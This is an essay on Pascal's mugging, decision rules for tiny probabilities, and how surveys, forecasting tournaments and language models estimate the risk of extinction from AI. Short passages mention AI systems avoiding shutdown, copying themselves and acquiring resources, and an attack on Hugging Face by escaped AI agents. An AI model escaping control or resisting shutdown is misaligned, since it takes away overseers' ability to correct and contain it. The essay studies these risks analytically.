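The arrows are a way of writing enormous numbers. 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but even if you gave his threat a probability with enough zeros after the decimal point to fill a book as long as the Bible, multiplying 3^^^^3 by it would hardly reduce the number. Anyone who goes by expected value should therefore apparently pay. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to calculate strictly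 this way would let such threats override everything else.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for the 10 livres in his wallet and offers to bring back 100 tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 1,000 and refuses. The mugger raises the offer to 20,000 livres. Pascal sensibly refuses again, because he thinks a thief is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100.

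The mugger now claims to have magic powers that can give Pascal any finite number of extra happy days. Pascal's probability that he has these powers, and will use them to keep any promise he makes, is 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 1 in 10^16. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10^18. The expected gain is

10^18 × (1 / 10^16) = 100 happy days.

The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. Because he is committed to maximising expected value and can find no mistake in the arithmetic, he hands over the wallet. The promised reward is finite, so he can't refuse by objecting to infinite values, as critics of Pascal's wager do.

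Pascal loses the argument even though he is practically certain that the mugger is lying. Most people would keep the wallet because the lie is obvious, but to refuse on principle, they need a reason to disregard the tiny chance that the mugger is telling the truth.

Pascal's earlier point that larger promises were less believable was a good one, but he gave it up by assigning the same probability to every promise, however large. If his probability for a promise of N happy days had always stayed below 1 in N, no offer would have been worth a day of his life. Yudkowsky doubted that probabilities fall this fast under the standard formal rules for preferring simple explanations, because a few extra symbols can make a number vastly larger without making the story much more complicated.

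Some of Yudkowsky's readers replied that paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. This works if the two chances are exactly equal, but with 3^^^^3 lives at stake the slightest difference would decide the matter. Another reader pointed out that once others found out, anyone could control a person who had paid, by inventing a big enough number. This is a good practical reason to refuse, but in the arithmetic it only adds to the harm of paying, and the mugger can outweigh that by raising the number of lives at stake.

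Yudkowsky had no satisfactory answer. He wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of “rationality” than give five dollars" to the mugger.

### The price of refusing

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses another story to show that it is hard to turn this refusal into a general rule. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. This seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

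After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 happy years that works with probability 0.999^50,000, which is less than 1 in 10^21. The ticket fails, and you die that night. Each trade looked like an improvement, but by making all of them you gave up a year of life for almost no chance of a longer one.

One way out is to refuse one of the trades. You then hold that, at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight drop in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. If you accept all the trades, you are reckless, because you will give up any certain good for a minute chance of a large enough prize. A third option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave this option aside, which lets preferences run in a circle.

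#### Ignoring small probabilities

In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a timid rule that treats probabilities below some threshold as zero. He called it Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed the idea in 1714. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes one of Monton's arguments as "YOLO", short for "you only live once". The argument is that maximising expected value works well if you make the same kind of bet often enough, but nobody lives long enough to be likely to win a one-in-a-quadrillion bet.

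Wilkinson replies that the world's fate depends on the choices of countless people, so unlikely bets could succeed for the group even if they rarely do for one person. But the group would have to be enormous. If everyone alive took Pascal's bet every day for a century, they would make about 3 × 10^14 bets and have roughly a 3% chance of even one success. That calculation assumes the bets are independent, which they aren't, because the magic either exists or doesn't. Wilkinson thinks the universe plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, but Monton could reasonably say that this doesn't help the people here.

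A bigger problem for the threshold is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely you describe it. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. If you ignore all of them, a 50% chance of ten happy years is worth nothing. Someone could similarly dismiss the risk of extinction from AI by splitting it into thousands of detailed scenarios, each below the threshold.

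Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by grouping outcomes according to how good they are. Except to break ties, you ignore the very best outcomes if their combined probability is below the threshold, and you treat the very worst the same way. A tiny change in probability can still make a huge difference at the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a chance just below it of saving 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of saving one life. The rule also permits bets just above the threshold that look reckless. A bet with a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of success is hardly more sensible than one with a 1 in 100,000 chance.

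Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude improbable outcomes stop caring about the difference between a small risk and a much smaller one. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the threshold rule leads either to circular preferences or to verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to avoid.

#### Putting a ceiling on value

You could also hold that value has an upper limit. If no number of extra happy days can be worth more than a million ordinary ones to Pascal, the mugger's best promise has an expected value of at most

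10^6 × (1 / 10^16) = 10^-10 happy days,

and Pascal keeps his wallet. A ceiling can also shrink Parfit's last step, because 10^16 future lives might be worth little more than the first few billion.

Beckstead and Thomas object that this makes people absurdly cautious near the ceiling. Suppose that 10^10 years of happy life would bring you very close to it. You then have to choose between two bets on a fair coin, so no extreme probabilities are involved. The first gives you 10^10 happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives you 10^80 happy years for heads, and an hour and one second of misery for tails. The extra happy years are worth almost nothing so close to the ceiling, so on this view you should turn them down to avoid one more second of misery.

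The amount of good already in the universe also matters. If wonderful things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the total may already be so near the ceiling that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would achieve almost nothing. Wilkinson similarly objects that the choices of anyone who rejects recklessness could depend on how uncertain they are about life in ancient Egypt, which those choices cannot affect.

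#### Accepting the long shot

Wilkinson accepts the reckless conclusion, which he calls fanaticism, at least for moral choices. In his main example, you have $2,000 to give away. Spending it on bednets will certainly save one person from malaria. It could instead pay for research into computing with an exotic form of matter, which has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. According to fanaticism, funding the research is the better choice even if the chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

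He knows that this seems wrong to most people, but he distrusts their intuitions about small probabilities. He relies partly on McClelland and colleagues' finding that some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a loss. But others in that experiment paid far too much, so it is weak evidence about people's intuitions when the chance is 1 in 10^100.

Recklessness also has strange consequences. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible. If these descendants are reckless, they will probably spend almost everything looking for it instead of building a utopia. They might never stop, because they might never become completely certain that it is impossible.

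Another problem comes from the St Petersburg gamble, which gives you a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The gamble is better than any result it can have, so whatever you won, you would want to give it back and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that a version of this puzzle affects reckless views in general, including those that don't use expected value.

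They call all the options "deeply unpalatable". Refusing to pay the mugger is still reasonable, but nobody has a simple principle that explains why without creating problems in other cases.

### Are AI warnings a Pascal's mugging?

Some critics dismiss warnings about extinction from AI as a Pascal's mugging. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 blog post, objected to the loose use of the term for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes.

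Like the comparison to Pascal's wager, this one fails against someone who puts the risk at 10%, as Geoffrey Hinton does. A 10% chance that all 8.2 billion people die amounts to 820 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Ignoring probabilities below 1 in 100,000, the example threshold that Beckstead and Thomas use, would not rule out Hinton's estimate, which is 10,000 times higher. Capping the value at stake would not justify dismissing the risk either, unless the cap were so low that the deaths of everyone alive hardly mattered.

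Low odds alone don't make an argument a Pascal's mugging. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that is certain to save one person with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten people on average, and choosing it is not obviously foolish. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,200 expected deaths, which would justify spending some money on prevention.

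The mugger also asks Pascal for a probability before choosing a promise big enough to outweigh it. Most people who warn about AI lack this advantage, because the number of people alive doesn't depend on a sceptic's estimate. If the sceptic puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 100 billion, the expected number of deaths is 0.08, and the argument from present lives fails.

Someone who then brings in Bostrom's 10^16 future lives acts more like the mugger. The expected loss rises to 100,000 lives, and if the sceptic lowers the probability again, a less conservative estimate of future lives can raise it again. The charge has real force here, but whether you should give in depends on the same unsolved choice between timidity and recklessness.

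Critics could also object to where the probability comes from. The mugger gets Pascal to name one by reminding him that everyone is fallible and asking, "how low a probability exactly?" Someone who gives a 1% chance of extinction only because they feel unable to rule it out arrives at that number in much the same way. Their estimate deserves less weight than one based on reasons to expect the disaster.

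The objection is also stronger when it concerns what one person can do, because a donor or researcher may have only a tiny chance of changing the outcome even if the risk is 10%. In 2013 Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. His calculation (10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives) closely resembles the one that persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet. Balfour makes the resemblance explicit in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where the mugger asks for a pint and argues from the tiny effects that everyday actions could have on humanity's long-term future.

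EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such causes to voting, where one person also has a very small chance of changing the result. The comparison is a good answer to the threshold rule, which ignores effects below a certain size. If 100,000 people each lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million, together they would lower it by one percentage point, saving 82 million lives in expectation. But if each of them ignored effects smaller than one in a million, none of them would act.

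Voters know which candidate their vote helps, but a researcher who joins an AI company to make its systems safer might also help it build dangerous ones sooner, and it is difficult to tell which effect is larger. The overall effect is so small and uncertain that the researcher may only be guessing that it does more good than harm.

Governments could change the risk by much more than one person can. A law that stopped companies from training the most dangerous systems might remove a large part of a 10% risk if other countries did the same. If they didn't, the law might only let a less careful developer take the lead. That is a serious objection, but an ordinary one about whether a policy would work.

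## A survey in which the answer format changed the estimate

Estimating the expected deaths from AI requires a probability, and most people don't have one in mind until somebody asks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make and use forecasts, found that a new way of asking could change the probability people gave by a factor of more than half a million.

The institute was running its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) debated threats to humanity and estimated their likelihood. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The organisers also surveyed the public for comparison.

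### One sample, two answers

The public sample was 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams. They first answered in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The 2% falls between the tournament medians for superforecasters (0.38%) and AI experts (3%). Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he first wondered whether he had learned anything from the experts that he couldn't have got from strangers on the internet.

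The researchers then went back to the same people and asked the question differently. They showed participants ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction by 2100.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | In percentages | As "1 in X", with examples | First answer divided by second |
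|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A 2% chance of extinction amounts to 164 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 273. Coleman and colleagues taught their participants about expected value, but this had a far smaller effect than changing the answer format.

AI's share of the total changed much less. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes the first time and half of it the second time. A ratio of medians isn't any particular person's opinion, but people seem to have had some idea of how AI compared with other threats and very little idea of how large any threat was.

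The follow-up changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which of the two lowered the estimates. To separate them, the researchers would have needed one group that answered in odds without examples and another that saw the examples but answered in percentages. Because the same people answered both times, the fall can't come from having recruited a less worried second group. But some may have taken the second request, with its list of rare events, as a hint that their first answer was too high.

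### Why the answers moved

People who answer in percentages may think mostly of whole numbers between 1 and 99. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely but not impossible could write 1% because it is the smallest number that comes to mind. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for chances below 1%, where a percentage needs decimals. Even so, the public gave tiny answers on the percentage scale in the tournament's data, with a median of 0.001% for extinction by AI before 2030.

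The "1 in X" format can cause confusion too. People comparing a 1 in 500 chance with a 1 in 700 chance sometimes think the second is larger, because 700 is the larger number. But this mistake can't explain the fall, because someone who made it and wanted to report a small risk would have written a small X, which means a high probability.

The examples probably acted as anchors, since people's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen. When the institute removed the rarest examples from the list in later work, several participants chose the lowest probability left. Karger says that these people could be badly miscalibrated, or could just be trying to say the risk is very low. If they mean only that it is very low, "1 in 30 million" means little more than "very unlikely", and the same people may have meant the same thing by 1% or 2%.

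When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, an interviewer asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, then suggested about 15%.

Replacing the numbers with words would not help. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought that a planned invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success, but their report to President Kennedy called this a "fair chance". *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words and numbers in a study of 1,202 people. Participants who got numbers, alone or next to the words, stayed closer to the intended meaning than those who got only words, and better distinguished low probabilities from high ones. People polled on whether extinction is "somewhat likely" may therefore interpret the phrase differently from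 what the pollsters meant.

Examples can also make people more accurate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably killed more people than lightning and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure helped because Rodriguez knew something about how the two dangers compare. It is much harder to know how the danger of lightning compares with that of extinction by AI.

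### Is the lower answer better?

The second answer is probably too low, so the examples probably did more than correct an exaggeration. If asteroid impacts like the one 66 million years ago happen about once in that many years, the chance of one in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is about 1 in 850,000. That is nearly 18 times the public's second estimate for extinction from all causes. A single impact is a poor basis for a rate, and some people might survive one, but the public's estimate also had to cover nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

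A very low estimate also requires great confidence in the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If the chance that the argument is flawed is far larger than the estimate, the estimate is suspect. Suppose someone argues that the risk from AI is 1 in 30 million, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The possible error alone contributes

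0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times the original estimate.

None of this shows that 5% is right, and other answers from the same sample don't fit together well. The median participant expected humanity to go extinct in the year 2500, but also expected only 9 billion more people to be born. At the current rate of roughly 130 million births a year, that total would be reached by about 2092. Williams considers the 9 billion figure too pessimistic even if birth rates fall. The institute didn't ask these participants for their reasons.

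### Are experts affected too?

Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the second format on superforecasters or specialists. He thinks the public's answers should still make people cautious about relying on the experts' numbers, since the public gave similar numbers until the format changed.

Another member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, expected a weaker effect in the tournament because most of the experts had already thought about these risks before taking part, and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but a much weaker effect could still matter. Lowering the AI experts' median by a factor of 600 instead of 600,000 would still take it from 3% to 1 in 20,000.

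The wording of a question can affect specialists' answers even when the scale stays the same. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked some of the AI researchers they surveyed how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This outcome is broader than extinction, and the question had no deadline. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high answers. Even without the top and bottom 5%, the answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

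Other researchers in the survey answered a narrower question, about the same outcome resulting from people being unable to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two questions, so no single researcher necessarily judged the narrower case more likely. But describing a specific way for things to go wrong may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The general question also had a median of 5% when it covered only the next 100 years.

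AI has changed so much since 2023 that these figures are better read as a record of what AI researchers believed then, though people still cite them as what researchers believe now.

### The same question put to 241 language models

In November 2026 Kauk put the general question from that survey to 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability between 0 and 1, with as many decimal places as it needed. The median was 10%, twice the researchers' median, and the answers varied much less than the researchers' had. The middle 90% lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. In 88% of the answers, the most likely cause given was loss of control over AI.

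This agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys of experts. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to such sources. Companies also influence the answers when they train models to behave in certain ways.

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. More capable models may assess the danger more accurately, or they may just have absorbed more of the writing about it. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate, though it did raise the upper end of the range the model gave as plausible.

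Kauk used only one prompt, in English, so it is unclear whether asking for odds and providing a list of rare events would lower the models' answers as it did the public's. The models could themselves anchor people's estimates, since someone who asks a chatbot about the risk before forming an opinion will probably start from a number near 10%.

### Should these numbers guide policy?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on such estimates. They say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take the number seriously without seeing the evidence. They argue that a government must justify restricting what people may do, and that a forecaster's number does not provide that justification.

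Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither method works for extinction by AI, because nothing like it has happened before and we have no reliable theory of how technology and its regulation will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Geoffrey Hinton would partly agree, since he calls his own estimate a wild guess.

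People often trust forecasters who have good track records. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a track record might not help here. Two forecasters predict different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except that she never goes below 1%, so she would call a one-in-a-million risk 1%. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster's score for each event is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

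Call the 1% floor e. It makes a difference only for events with a probability below e, which are a fraction e of the total. For each of those events, it lowers the second forecaster's expected score by an amount of the order of e, so her average loss over all events is of the order of e². Luck also affects the scores. It gives them a variance of about 0.1 per event, so an average over N events is uncertain by roughly √(0.1/N). To detect the difference, this uncertainty has to be much smaller than e², which means that N must be of the order of

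1 / e⁴ = 1 / 0.01⁴ = 100,000,000.

Nobody will ever make a hundred million forecasts. But the number is this large mainly because few of the events are rare and the forecasters predict different ones. Suppose instead that they answer the same questions, and that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. The average difference between their scores is then about e/4, or 0.0025 per question, and the variance of that difference is also about 0.0025. For a 95% chance that the better forecaster comes out ahead, the number of questions needed is roughly

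1.645² × 0.0025 / 0.0025² ≈ 1,080.

A research group could collect that many, so it should be possible to find out who exaggerates rare risks in general. But Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to doubt that someone who is good at estimating deaths from lightning and bee stings is also good at estimating the risk of extinction by AI. The tournament's early results give them some support, because forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks.

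Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule can push estimates higher still, since a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty if it happens, while one who guesses somewhat too high loses little. Narayanan and Kapoor say there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but they set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. That is a reasonable rule for deciding when a government may use its power, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

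#### Learning to ask about small probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute took the public's answers as a reason to study how people judge very small probabilities. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), it explains that people give a very unlikely event too much weight when asked to think about it. The institute planned to test whether skilled forecasters can judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer. It was also trying out questions that ask whether a risk is larger or smaller than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

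By September 2024, Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment. Karger said that some ways of asking about rare events were producing more accurate answers than others, but that only a few hundred people had taken part so far and the result might not last. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among the institute's future work.

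#### The number behind a decision

Karger argues against discarding the numbers because decision-makers rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. Politicians who hold hearings on extinction from AI are assuming that the risk is big enough to deserve their time, and if they then let companies carry on, they are assuming it is small enough to accept. If they state a probability, others can at least disagree with it. Harvard Kennedy School's (2026) account of a conference where Karger and Philip Tetlock spoke also describes probabilities as useful whenever people have to act under uncertainty.

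Suppose a government is considering a pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems. It expects the pause to remove a tenth of the risk of extinction by 2100, and to cost a million lives by delaying new medicines. If p is the probability of extinction by AI without the pause, the expected gains and losses are equal when

p × 0.1 × 8,200,000,000 = 1,000,000,

which gives p ≈ 0.12%. A government that cares only about the number of lives and rejects the pause is acting as if the risk were below 0.12%. It doesn't need an exact estimate, because it only has to decide which side of 0.12% the risk is on. Unfortunately, the public's two medians are on opposite sides. At 2%, the pause would save 16.4 million lives on average, and at 1 in 30 million it would save 27.

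Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government may reject the pause for a different reason, namely that it can't justify the pause to the people it would burden. This is a fair point about legitimacy, and someone who rejects a pause on these grounds doesn't need to have any probability in mind. But they also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. That claim compares the risk under restrictions with the risk without them, and the evidence for it has the same gaps as the evidence for any p(doom).

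They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Karger similarly suggests that people whose estimates differ tenfold might still agree on making AI companies liable for the harm they cause. A pause is harder to agree on because most of its benefit depends on the risk being large.

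## A forecasting tournament that did not produce agreement

The survey in which a new answer format sharply lowered the public's estimates was a side project of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the tournament, people who knew more about the threats than the public did, or had more practice at forecasting, spent four months of 2022 trying to persuade each other about the same questions, but hardly anyone changed their mind.

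*Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for tournaments of this kind, describes debates about the distant future as likely to stall because we lack "reliable ways to weigh clashing claims". According to Scott Alexander's post *The Extinction Tournament* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the organisers' plan was roughly to combine specialists, who know the subject, with superforecasters, who are good at turning that knowledge into probabilities. They hoped the two groups might do better together than apart.

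### Paying people to persuade each other

The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, either specialists or superforecasters. Next they joined teams that mixed the two groups, and finally they read the work of another team. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

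Some questions would not resolve until 2100, too late to pay participants for accuracy, so the organisers tried paying bonuses to those who wrote persuasive explanations and also predicted other participants' forecasts well. People who are good at predicting their colleagues' forecasts may also have good judgement about the future, but nobody will know until more of the questions resolve.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to under 5,000. This definition of extinction is slightly broader than the death of everyone.

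| Median estimate, by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | First figure divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that the groups' estimates were furthest apart on AI in percentage points. The ratio between their estimates was almost as large for extinction by nuclear war as for AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile humanity is in general.

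Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, and offering money for persuading others made little difference. Some participants who commented on the announcement partly blamed the format. One remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hurriedly written notes, and feedback that often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the question. Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted they ever had in a comment thread. The dropout rate was 51% among the specialists and 19% among the superforecasters.

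Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI in any depth, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Another critic, who had taken part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If they were right, a smaller group with better experts and more time should have come closer to agreeing.

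### Eight more weeks

The institute tried this in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two specialists, had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the project's researchers expected them to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

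The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's view.

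The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below a trillion dollars for a million years. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes a permanent loss of control that most people survive.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
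| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Lowest and highest at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics can't take much credit for the drop from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. A fourth had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover that people survive. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typo.

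The medians also make each group look more united than it was. The highest estimate among the sceptics was 20,000 times the lowest, while the concerned group's median was only about 170 times the sceptics' median. The highest sceptic estimate and the lowest concerned estimate ended up less than half a percentage point apart.

To test whether the groups understood each other, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides. The lists matched well. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for worry is mostly theory. The concerned participants attributed much the same points to them. A few people still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and someone who can repeat an argument may not fully appreciate it. But the match between the lists is fairly strong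 evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the argument yet.

The two groups disagreed about more than whether a few people might survive somewhere remote. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%, while the sceptical group's was 1%.

### Looking for evidence that would settle it

Participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of them and slower ones on four. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their 2100 estimate would be if it happened.

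The best crux for bringing people together concerned METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Would METR or a similar organisation conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild? Two participants, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, illustrate how little even this question would help. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, so they started 22.7 points apart. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, leaving them about 30.3 points apart. If evaluators didn't, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would be 19.2 points. Combining their views on how likely the finding was gives a probability of about 22%, so the gap they should expect afterwards is

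0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

Years of waiting would therefore reduce the disagreement by about one point, mostly because Yael would worry less if nothing happened. The attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents fits the finding better than its absence, although it doesn't establish all three abilities.

A low figure here doesn't mean that evidence is powerless. Anyone who expects to change their mind in a particular direction should have changed it already, so the average of a person's possible future estimates has to equal their present one. If a sceptic at 0.1% gives a probability q to ending up at 1% or more, then

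q × 1% ≤ 0.1%,

and q can't be above 10%. Sceptics who are confident now must also be confident that they won't see anything alarming. If they are wrong about that, the evidence could move them much further than they expect.

Several popular topics had almost no effect on people's estimates. The median person in each group would not have changed their estimate on learning that the US economy had grown by 4% a year, that AI had become a partisan issue, that the government required tests before companies released AI systems, or that AI systems had written academic review articles and hit apps by themselves. Some of these questions may have had little effect because of their wording. For example, both groups cared about whether AI systems with different aims would all tend to seek power, but the question was about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this, which seemed too easy to produce to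 be informative.

The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The sceptical group's median was 2%, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. Participants also disagreed about whether such growth would be bad news. If it happened, ten would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, eight would lower it and four would not change it. Some thought growth this fast would prove that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought it would prove that people could control AI.

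Of the questions resolving by 2030, each group would learn most from people on its own side changing their minds. Sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming worried, and concerned participants from alignment researchers becoming less worried. If at least three of five named researchers, including Paul Christiano, halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. One sceptic said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so he saw no reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

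This could be tribal loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it is more likely to be reasonable. If you trust someone's judgement and they change their mind, they have probably seen something that would change yours. Even so, each side discounts the people who know most about the other side's case.

### A shared worry on different timetables

At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included AI causing extinction, AI halving the world's population, and AI making life so bad that people rated it below 4 out of 10.

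| Median chance of a bad outcome from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each row is a separate median.) Over the whole period, the groups' estimates are 30% and 40%, which is close for people whose initial estimates differed by a factor of 250. But much of this agreement comes from widening the question to include futures in which people survive but are miserable. The sceptics thought a large fall in wellbeing by 2100 through human misuse of AI was slightly more likely than the concerned group did, at 4% against 2%. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the medians were still 0.02% among the sceptics and 12% in the concerned group.

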